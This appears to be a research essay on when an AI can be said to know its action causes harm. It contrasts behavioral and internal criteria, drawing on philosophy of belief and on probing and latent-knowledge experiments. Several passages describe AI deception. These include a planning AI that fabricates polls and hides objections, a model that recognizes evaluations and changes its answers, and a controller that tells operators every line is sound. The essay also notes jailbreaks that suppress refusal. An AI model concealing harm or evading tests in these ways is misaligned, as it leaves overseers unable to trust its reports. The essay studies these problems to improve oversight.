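Cross-examination uses only the AI's outputs and relies on the connections between facts. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. Similarly, if the vault's AI says that the diamond is on its pedestal, an examiner, who might be another AI as in debate, can ask what a hand reaching for it would touch. The risk is that the examiner does the AI's reasoning for it. A chemist could lead the AI that designed a destructive compound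 through fifty small questions, each of which it answers correctly, until it concludes that the compound is dangerous. If the chemist chose those questions because the danger was already obvious to a chemist, the AI's last answer is poor evidence of what it knew. Asking the same questions about harmless compounds would be a fairer test.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no simple question reveals, sometimes by changing very little of the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. It is hard to see how so few weights could have held the whole ability, so most of it was probably there before fine-tuning.

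On the last rung, the reporter is in effect a probe that answers in sentences. If E includes such reporters, a system knows whatever they can decode from its activations, and the behavioral criterion becomes the weak version of the internal one. A powerful reporter could factor 8,633 itself, and the criterion would then count the model as knowing the factors. The stronger internal criterion would still differ, because it requires the system to use the information. A purely behavioral criterion has to stop at a lower rung, arguably before any training.

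### Teaching and revealing

If fine-tuning on a few thousand labeled compounds gets the chemistry AI to call its own design "destructive", it may have learned this from the labels, or it may have known already. Its behavior before training does not show which. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden capability and a missing one can look identical until training begins.

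The best check is to run the same procedure on a model that lacks the information. If that model also learns to give the right answers, the procedure probably taught them. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions brought out substantial reasoning ability in a model with 32 billion weights, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse. This suggests that the examples did not contain the whole skill, but the smaller models may have been worse at learning from them. A better control would be a model that learns equally well and lacks only the fact in question.

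Such a control is easy to make for facts about a particular situation. Investigators can delete the maintenance record from the grid controller's input and repeat the training. If the controller still predicts the failure, the answer is coming from somewhere other than the record. The control is much harder to make for general knowledge, because nobody has a version of a leading AI model that learned everything except, say, toxicology.

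Donoway and colleagues offer a measure of how much a model takes from its training data. Let ℓᵢ be the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example (again a negative logarithm), and let L be the final model's average error on new examples. With n examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when the model gives each answer a 50% chance. A model that guesses on eight examples and then answers perfectly has absorbed about eight bits, while one that guesses on 2,000 examples first has absorbed about 2,000. With random labels, the total is near zero on average, because the labels contain nothing that helps with new cases.

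A low figure suggests that training revealed an existing ability. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the questioner wants. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits, sometimes from a single example, can bring out much of a model's best performance when the model already had the ability.

But a model can also learn a simple shortcut from a few bits. If tampering always occurs with one particular valve setting, a handful of examples could teach the model to output "tampering" whenever it sees that setting, even if it knew nothing about tampering before. A control model would learn the same shortcut about as quickly, so the control is still needed. Donoway and colleagues also caution that their measure depends on the training algorithm and concerns how well the model predicts rather than what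 it represents.

Reporters also need a control, because they have their own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied language models that describe another model's activations in words. One trained reporter based on Llama 3 answered 64% of simple factual questions correctly, such as which currency a country uses. The same base model also scored 64% when given only the original text, without activations. When the researchers gave the two models different knowledge, the reporter often answered from its own knowledge instead of the other model's. A true answer from a reporter is therefore weak evidence about the system under investigation unless the reporter does worse without the activations.

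### Masks and finks

A system might also have the fact and fail to report it when tested. Philosophers have studied this problem for *dispositions*, which are properties like fragility that show only in certain conditions. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several counterexamples. Packing material can *mask* a glass's fragility by stopping it from breaking, although the glass is as fragile as before. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire just before a conductor touches it, so touching the wire would never show that it had been live. The opposite version, called a *fink*, makes a dead wire live just as someone tests it.

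All of these have counterparts in AI. Training meant to bring out a fact the model already knows acts like a fink if it teaches the model that fact. Training a model to refuse certain questions acts like packing material. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found a case in which an earlier ability survived under a learned "wrapper" and came back when researchers removed the wrapper. A model that detects an evaluation and changes its answers resembles the wire that goes dead.

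Masks are the easier problem, because the definition requires only that some procedure in E elicit the report, and that procedure can remove the mask. Schwitzgebel's account of excuses helps show when this is reasonable. Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge but says nothing, because speaking would set off a bomb. His silence doesn't count against the belief, since it has a specific cause and he would talk if the bomb were gone. If Joe denies having beer and nothing explains the denial, we would naturally conclude that he doesn't know it is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general rule separates good excuses from bad ones. To avoid mistaking ignorance for hidden knowledge, an investigator who thinks a model's knowledge is masked should therefore identify the mask and show that the model gives the report once the mask is removed.

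The wire that goes dead is a harder case. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis proposed looking at the object's intrinsic properties. Roughly, a wire is live if it has some property, such as free electrons, that would together with the touch cause a current if the wire kept that property for long enough. The equivalent for an AI would be stored information that would have produced a true report if the test had not interfered. This is a good reply, but it makes the criterion much less behavioral, because investigators would have to look inside the model to find that information. Copies help only when the test does lasting damage, for instance when fine-tuning overwrites the fact. They don't help if every copy recognizes the test.

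The philosophers Choi and Gundersen keep the simple analysis. They argue that a packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Likewise, one could say that the model knows only relative to tests it can't recognize. This is consistent with the definition, but an overseer who has only recognizable tests would then have to say that the model lost knowledge when it got better at recognizing them.

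### Answers that follow the questioner

A system may also produce a true report in the wrong way. A foam dish is not fragile, but if someone nearby hates the sound it makes and tears it apart whenever anything strikes it, the dish behaves as if it were fragile. Similarly, a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would think, so it correctly says that the diamond is there when that person would correctly think so.

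The definition excludes the human simulator if it covers situations with hidden tampering, but such tampering also fools the people scoring the answers. The scorers can get around this by knowing more than the questioner the system has learned to expect. For example, they can present the system with a questioner who sees only one camera while they watch a second. They then change what the questioner sees without moving the diamond. If the system's answer changes, its earlier true reports were poor evidence that it knew where the diamond was.

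A system might learn to predict these better-informed people, and then the test would work only for facts those people know. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, indicating which level applies, and then asking for the answers an ideal overseer would accept. If this worked, it would not matter that the model was predicting its questioner, because it would need the facts to predict what a fully informed questioner would accept. But nobody can train on examples from an ideal overseer, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from imperfect overseers.

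### Belief as a pattern of behavior

Dispositionalists define belief by behavior, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates why with the imaginary case of Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. For a dispositionalist, inner representations matter only because they produce the pattern of behavior.

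That pattern includes far more than reports. Gilbert Ryle, whose 1949 work helped start this tradition, wrote that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will readily say so, but will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. Robert Stalnaker later defined believing P as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true, a definition Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *AI Wellbeing*. Stalnaker also defines desire in terms of belief, so an observer has to work out both together. For example, a person who expects rain but likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home.

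Schwitzgebel adds private dispositions, such as feeling surprise at an empty fridge, and treats a belief as a loose cluster of dispositions, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. One of his examples is Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but becomes suspicious when he comes home with bloodshot eyes. In his view, there is no further fact about what she really believes beyond a full description of her dispositions. This counts against treating the disposition to report under elicitation as decisive. An AI that admits a danger under one prompt but otherwise plans as though there were none might be in the same in-between state as Geraldine.

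Interpretationists start from an observer trying to make sense of behavior. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well, and better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device would. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time. Both accepted that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that no further fact then makes one of them correct. If they are right, there might be no answer to whether an AI knew its action would cause harm, even if investigators had a complete record of everything it did and would do.

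In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) applied similar ideas to computers, mainly for practical reasons. Someone with a program's full code may still be unable to observe its current state or simulate it fast enough to predict its behavior. If a shared computer won't run a job, a technician can make good progress by asking whether it "believes" that the user's quota has run out. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because this helps the person repairing it.

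That thermostat can neither report the cold nor respond to it. McCarthy's account was only partly behavioral, because he wanted to assign beliefs to a machine's internal states and then judge the assignment as a whole. A good assignment should be largely consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and explain what the machine does as an attempt to reach its goals. It should also avoid unnecessary beliefs, so that stones get none. It should count the machine's assertions as beliefs unless it also gives the machine a goal that involves lying. On this approach, a false report does not show ignorance if lying would better explain the rest of the machine's behavior.

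### Reporting and acting

A system can be disposed to act on information without being disposed to report it. Schwitzgebel describes a driver who turns the wheel at exactly the right moment to enter a driveway but could not say when that is. An AI might avoid worn power lines without being able to say that they are worn.

Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and colleagues (2023) define belief entirely by action in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper on AI deception. An agent believes a proposition p if it acts as it would if it observed that p was true, and would have acted differently if it observed that p was false. Suppose a grid controller would reroute power if it saw that a line was about to fail, and would otherwise use the line. If it reroutes the power without being shown anything about the line, then by this definition it believes the line will fail, even if it tells its operators that every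 line is sound. This makes the definition useful for studying deception, where the system's own statements can't be trusted.

Inferring knowledge from actions works less well for knowledge of harm. A controller rewarded in training only for delivering power might overload a line whether or not it expected the line to fail. The overload would then not show whether the controller knew about the harm and didn't care, or didn't know. An honest answer to a question could distinguish these cases. Investigators could also reward a copy of the controller for keeping the lines intact and see whether it avoids worn lines from the start, or only after it has burned out several and could have learned from them.

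## Cases where the two criteria disagree

An AI meets both criteria if it represents a danger, relies on that representation when it acts, and reports the danger when asked. The criteria disagree when the AI represents the danger but doesn't report it, or reports the danger without representing it. The cases below use the stronger version of the internal criterion, which requires the AI to rely on the representation when it acts, and a behavioral criterion that excludes reporters trained on the AI's activations.

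### A hazard the system cannot put into words

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into from its chemical sequence. Shah and colleagues credit it with "an intuitive understanding of proteins that far exceeds that of any human". Suppose a successor designs protein drugs, and one of its internal features tracks whether a protein will clump in the bloodstream. The model uses this feature to choose designs, but it outputs only a list of atom positions. It then proposes a protein that clumps and injures patients.

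The model meets the internal criterion for knowing that the protein would clump, but not the behavioral one, because nobody can question a model that outputs only positions, and teaching it to explain itself might exceed any reasonable budget. Christiano and colleagues find it "very plausible" that a model able to explain why a protein folds as it does would cost much more to train than a more powerful AlphaFold that only made predictions. They imagine a future in which training such predictors is the best way to understand biology, and people know little about them except that they work.

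It seems wrong to call this model ignorant, but a defender of the behavioral criterion has two replies. The first is that the model has a skill rather than knowledge of facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, knowing how to ride a bicycle differs from knowing that Seoul is the capital of Korea, and it is hard to see the first as a kind of belief. The second reply is that tracking and using information is a weak test of knowledge. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down toward the sediment and away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnet tracks a hazard and guides behavior, yet few people would say that a bacterium knows surface water is dangerous. The philosopher Fred Dretske counted the magnet as a representation but required a whole network of such systems, shaped partly by learning, before speaking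 of belief. He thought that how rich the network must be was mostly a question of terminology. A protein model is far richer than a magnet, so the second reply weakens the internal criterion's case that the model knew but does not refute it.

The other reply is that overseers need a warning, not an explanation. It might take little training to get the model to output "clumps" or "does not clump", and overseers could then apply the behavioral criterion to this fact. That works for hazards that people have already met and can label, but they would have no labels for a new kind of hazard, and perhaps no word for it.

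### Harm worked out only on request

The grid controller from earlier represents a worn line and a planned overload, but until an operator asks, it does not conclude that the line will fail. It therefore meets the behavioral criterion for knowing that its action would cause harm, but not the internal one.

When the controller could very easily have inferred the failure, the internal criterion's verdict that it didn't know is hard to defend. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* points out that people believe the number of planets is less than 9, less than 10, less than 11 and so on, and nobody stores all these beliefs separately. Representationalists usually respond by allowing implicit beliefs. Daniel Dennett suggests that a person implicitly believes whatever they could swiftly derive from something they explicitly believe. If the internal criterion includes implicit beliefs, then by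 that criterion the controller did know about the failure.

But swiftness is a matter of degree, and there is no obvious place to draw a line between the short step from "worn and overloaded" to "will fail" and a thousand-step engineering calculation. It is also unclear whether to count steps or time, since an AI may finish in a minute what would take an engineer a week. Saying that the controller could derive the failure also describes what it would do if prompted, so the internal criterion now depends partly on dispositions.

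In the encyclopedia's example, a chess program has many specific strategies that together make it bring its queen out early in almost every game. The program has no stored instruction to do this and could not quickly derive one. If the habit alone were enough for a belief, the representational view might no longer differ from the dispositional one.

A defender of the internal criterion might do better to keep the strict verdict. An overseer deciding whether to approve the plan needs to know what questioning the controller would reveal in time, but someone asking afterwards why the controller chose the plan needs to know what influenced the choice, and the coming failure did not. We would probably call a person in the controller's position careless, which doesn't imply that they knew.

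### Two facts that never meet

A system might also fail to draw the conclusion when someone asks for it directly. Suppose a hospital's prescribing AI has read that a patient takes a blood thinner and represents the fact that a certain antibiotic strengthens blood thinners. It prescribes the antibiotic and, when asked, says the prescription is safe. It identifies the risk of bleeding only when an examiner has it list the patient's medicines and say how the antibiotic affects each one.

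By the internal criterion, the AI did not know about the danger if it had a feature for each fact but none for their combination. Whether it had a feature for the combination may depend on how it stores information. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* contrasts maps with sentences. Moving a mountain north on a map immediately changes its distance from the coast, but someone who stores distances as separate sentences has to work out the new distance. If the AI's model of the patient was like a map, it might have represented the danger as soon as it had both facts. Investigators therefore cannot assume that the conclusion was missing just because the AI never stated it.

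The behavioral verdict depends on which procedures are allowed. If they include cross-examination, the AI knew, even though it had just answered the plain question wrongly and in good faith. This seems to attribute knowledge too readily. On traditional dispositional accounts, someone who believes P is disposed to accept Q once shown that P implies Q. The AI's late admission is then evidence that it believed the two facts, but little evidence of whether it already believed in the danger. A defender of the behavioral criterion could allow only questions that the hospital asks about every prescription. If a routine checklist reveals the danger, the overseers could have learned about it without already suspecting it.

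Another option is to require that anyone who knows some facts also knows what follows from them. Fierro and colleagues describe several definitions of knowledge that differ on this point. One, based on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view of knowledge as true belief, requires a system that knows something to believe everything that logically follows from it. A looser one, based on J. L. Austin, requires only that the system probably believes the relevant consequences. A definition based on justification has no such requirement.

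The stricter definitions do not count the prescribing AI as knowing about the danger. They require a system that knows a combination of facts to believe what those facts imply. Because the AI does not believe in the danger, it also does not count as knowing the combination of facts that implies it. No real system could meet the strictest version of this requirement, because a million stored facts form about 500 billion pairs, and some conclusions need three facts or more.

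### Block's table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine meant to show that no pattern of behavior, actual or potential, is enough for intelligence. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Suppose a huge team writes out all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what a particular person would say, and stores them in the machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. In Block's view the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything for an hour.

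Block was writing about intelligence, but engineers could in principle build a grid controller in the same way. They would work out in advance which lines would fail, then store an action for every possible set of sensor readings and an answer for every possible conversation. When asked whether its plan will burn out a line, the machine always answers correctly, so it meets the behavioral criterion for knowing. It does not meet the internal criterion, because the stored answer produces only the printed words, and the action comes from a separate entry. If someone changed the stored answer from "yes" to "no", the machine would still carry out the same plan.

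Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The resulting play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence that the player is brilliant. Likewise, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. In the grid version, the engineers, not the machine, knew about the failure.

Critics object that nobody could build such a machine. Block estimates that an hour of conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviorist is making a claim about what intelligence is. A behaviorist could rule out the machine by requiring a method whose demands do not grow explosively with the length of the conversation. Block treats this as conceding his point, because it is a condition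 on the machine's internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior rather than its internal processes. This argument seems unlikely to help with knowledge of harm, since the grid machine is assumed to answer correctly in every situation.

A defender of the behavioral criterion can also accept that the machine knew. An overseer with a complete table of true answers would have little reason to care whether the machine understood them. A partial table is more worrying. Block suggests that a machine with fewer stored conversations and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people. Similarly, a language model might memorize correct answers to a list of safety questions without using them in its planning. It would do badly on anything outside the list, so investigators need to test it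 on situations it could not have memorized.

### Harm that the system conceals

In one of Shah and colleagues' scenarios, an AI helps to plan a city and wants to give every neighborhood the same layout. It is aware most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls that show support and hides the negative feedback. The AI knows about the objections by the internal criterion, because this information determines which feedback it hides. But if it denied the objections when asked, a behavioral criterion that allowed only plain questions would wrongly count it as ignorant.

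Philosophers have long raised this kind of objection to behavioral accounts of the mind. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of someone in Moscow in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but doesn't say so. A dispositionalist can reply, as with Joe's silence about the beer in his fridge, that this person would speak up if the political climate changed.

Block describes a more general repair, which replaces dispositions with capacities. A disposition is roughly a list of statements such as "given this input, the system produces that output". A capacity also includes an internal state in the condition, as in "given this input and this state, the system produces that output". Someone who pretends to be stupid still has the capacity to answer well, because they would do so if their motives were different. The planning AI likewise has the capacity to report the objections,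 since it would report them if honesty served its goals. Block thinks this solves the problem of pretenders but not that of the table machine, which has the capacity to answer everything.

The repair requires deciding which changes to the AI's internal state are allowed. Changing its motives seems fair, but adding the missing fact does not. If the criterion allows only the procedures overseers actually use, an AI that recognizes every attempt to change its motives and keeps lying would still count as ignorant.

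A defender could then look at more than the AI's answers. An AI unaware of the objections could hardly have hidden only the negative feedback. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar sign, which is that a model probably knows its answer is wrong if it denies that an event happened but correctly predicts the event's observable consequences. If the planning AI reported that residents were content but forecast angry crowds at the next council meeting, the forecast would indicate that it knew otherwise. This is good evidence of knowledge, but using it changes the criterion from what the system can be brought to report to how it behaves in general.

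The capacity repair does not help with the human simulator in the SmartVault, because the simulator's false answers do not come from a motive to deceive.

### A worked example with 40 harmful plans

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which 40 would cause harm. Overseers question the AI about every plan, obtain every report that their procedures could produce, and reject a plan whenever a report reveals that it would cause harm. They make no errors of judgment and reject no harmless plans.

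| Harmful plans | Does the AI represent and use the harm? | Can it report the harm? | Behavioral criterion | Internal criterion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Knowing harm | Knowing harm | Caught |
| 10 | Yes | No | Mistake | Knowing harm | Goes through |
| 2 | No | Yes, because questioning prompts the inference | Knowing harm | Mistake | Caught |
| 8 | No | No | Mistake | Mistake | Goes through |

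The overseers catch 22 of the 40 harmful plans and approve the other 18. By the behavioral criterion, the AI knew that only the 22 they caught were harmful, so oversight stopped every plan the AI knew would cause harm, and the other 18 were mistakes. By the internal criterion, the AI knew that 30 of the plans were harmful and the overseers caught only 20 of those, so oversight failed. The remaining 10 plans were mistakes, two of which the overseers happened to catch through questioning.

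A developer could therefore say that oversight caught 100% of knowing harms, and a critic could say 67%, while agreeing on what happened. The choice of criterion determines whether 12 plans count as knowing harm or as mistakes, but the same 18 plans go through and do the same damage either way.

The behavioral score also fails to reflect improvements. Suppose better questioning lets the AI report three of the 10 harms that it previously represented but could not report. Only 15 harmful plans now go through, and the internal score rises from 20 out of 30 to 23 out of 30. The behavioral score stays at 100%, because the new method adds the same three plans both to those that the AI counts as knowing were harmful and to those that the overseers catch. A developer who uses the behavioral criterion would also need to publish the number of harmful plans that got through.

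Real overseers would not have this table. Anyone who could only question the AI could not distinguish the 10 harms it represented but could not report from the 8 it did not represent.

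## What experiments show about the gap between represented and reported knowledge

Researchers can try to measure how much a model represents but doesn't report by comparing its activations with its answers. Most of these experiments use trivia or logic puzzles rather than questions about harm, because the answers are easy to check.

### Facts that a probe ranks correctly

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap for facts such as which company makes a certain bus. They define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. A scoring method uses the model to give every plausible answer a number. The model's knowledge of a fact, relative to that method, is

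K = (pairs in which the correct answer outscores the wrong one) ÷ (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer).

A method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to words in its output, and internal if it can also use the model's activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

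The researchers tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. The internal method for scoring answers was a linear probe trained on other questions. The external methods used the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

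One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
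| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly (K) | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, and none of its 1,000 samples was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to those samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

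The probe tests only decodability, the weak version of the internal criterion. The researchers did not edit the activations to test whether the models used the information the probe decoded. Their external methods also cover only the most basic behavioral tests, with one wording per question and no fine-tuning or cross-examination. The definition compares the probe with every possible external method, but an experiment can try only a few, and a better one might close part of the gap. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking it whether an answer was correct worked much better than looking at what it would write.

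The probe is also of limited use to someone who doesn't already have the right answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. An overseer with a similar probe for dangers could confirm a danger that somebody had already thought of, but might never get the model to name a new one.

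### Earlier truth probes and their critics

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early method for finding truth inside a language model, which used no labels. The method turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and looked for a direction in the model's activations that gave them probabilities adding up to one. This direction often separated true statements from false ones, even when a misleading prompt made the model's own answers worse.

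Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other features meet the same requirement. When they added a character's opinion to the text, the method could find the direction for that opinion instead of the direction for the truth.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. Their best probe, which was trained with labels, recovered 89% of the accuracy lost in the "Bob" prompts, measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is encouraging for the plan of training a reporter on easy cases and using it on hard ones, but the researchers had created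 the errors themselves, in models that could already give the right answers. A model that had never learned to answer people truthfully might represent the facts in a form that is harder for a probe to read.

Later work made these results look less general. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that models encode information about whether their answers are true, but that a probe trained on one skill does not work on every other skill. Servedio (2025) objected that many studies had used unrealistic synthetic statements. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something. They found a class of false answers whose activations largely overlap with those of true ones, and standard detectors fail on these answers. If a model confidently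 recalls a wrong fact about a drug's safety, a truth probe may therefore treat it like a correct one. The probe may still be reading the model correctly, since the model itself may be mistaken.

Probes may also be detecting information that is not private to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own activations did no better than probes on a different model's. The researchers suspected this was because models tend to get the same questions right. Whether another AI had the same knowledge matters little when judging what an AI knew, but the result means that a successful probe may be picking up how hard a question is rather than the model's knowledge of the answer.

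### How much the output probabilities already contain

A model's internal activations can also encode the right answer when its output is wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a language model with 0.6 billion weights a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning. The model answered "YES" every time. Yet a linear probe on the model's activations, tested on logical structures it had not seen in training, scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time.

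Most of this information had reached the model's output. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES", and this margin ranked conclusions correctly 89% of the time. But even the invalid conclusions had margins in favor of "YES". Moving the cutoff to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Larger models of the same family needed less of this correction.

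| Weights | Accuracy of plain answers | Ranking by the margin | Ranking by the probe | Accuracy with a new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 88.7% | 96.4% | 81.0% |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 92.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 94.2% |

The largest model's plain answers were worse than the middle one's because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

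Giving the smallest model four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 81.4%, almost exactly as much as moving the cutoff did. The examples barely changed how well the margin ranked the conclusions, so they seem mostly to have revealed what the model had already worked out. A behavioral criterion that allows only a plain question would therefore judge this model unable to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, while one that also allows worked examples would judge it usually able to.

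Some of the probe's success did not depend on logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still rank the conclusions correctly 82% of the time, partly because a negated sentence often looks implausible on its own. A probe for dangerous plans could similarly learn to recognize plans that merely sound dangerous. In a second task, about an ant moving on a grid, the answer could not be guessed from the conclusion alone. The smallest model again always said "YES". On short paths, the probe ranked conclusions correctly 70% of the time, and the margin did so 59% of the time. On longer paths, both were close to chance, so there was little sign that the model had an answer to elicit.

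Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. However, a badly placed cutoff cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared how models rank answers, and moving a cutoff changes only a model's yes-or-no answers. The probe's lead over the margin is a better basis for comparing the two studies. In the logic task, that lead had almost disappeared at 8 billion weights, while *Inside-Out* found large gaps in models of about that size. The difference is probably due partly to the tasks, since checking an argument on the page is unlike recalling who published an obscure record. Neither study tested a model close to the size of today's strongest systems.

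How well a model expresses doubt also depends on what it has learned to say. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million weights only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of premodern China. They gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event, such as a famous poet passing the imperial examination and then presenting the art of flying. The model's average *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the real events with invented details.

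The model's writing did not show the same distinction. It used phrases of uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, officials often begin with "This foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail, so the model had learned the phrase as a form of politeness. The comparison comes from seven stages of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. Perplexity separated real from invented history in six of the eight models, including English and Japanese ones, but not in the two smallest Japanese models. None of the eight reliably expressed its uncertainty.

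Chen and colleagues call perplexity an internal signal, but it comes from output probabilities, so *Inside-Out* would count it as external. Their experiment compares what an outsider can calculate from those probabilities with what the model writes. Low perplexity also doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows an event took place. The phrase for one general's march from Longxi appeared 40 times in the training texts, while the phrase for an invented campaign never appeared, so familiar wording alone could have lowered the perplexity. Fine-tuning might supply the missing expressions of doubt. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and others, who taught GPT-3 to state its confidence fairly accurately.

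The gap can also disappear in a stronger model. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) tested whether models recognize analogies. For rhetorical analogies, probing open models worked much better than prompting them, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.91 with prompting alone, about as high as the probes. For analogies between stories, probing and prompting worked about equally badly on the open models. An investigator who finds a gap in one model on one task therefore cannot assume it exists in other models or tasks.

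### Recognizing harm and refusing to help

A model that helps with a harmful request might not have recognized the harm, or it might have recognized it and complied anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference in the activations of Llama and Qwen chat models. At the end of the user's request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to help. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

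The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. When they added this direction to the model's activations as it read a harmless request, the model refused. It also refused when they added a refusal direction. To tell the two effects apart, they attached a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", but with the refusal direction it generally still answered "No".

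In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal, because refusing means declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may only make the model produce words of refusal, which could mean something else in another context. This exchange casts doubt on what the refusal direction represents, but not on the evidence that the other direction changed the model's judgment of harm.

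This result comes closer to meeting the stronger internal criterion than *Inside-Out* does, because the edits affected both the model's judgment and its behavior. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Further training that taught a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. On one Qwen model, a detector they built from this signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. In such cases, a model's compliance is poor evidence that it failed to recognize the harm.

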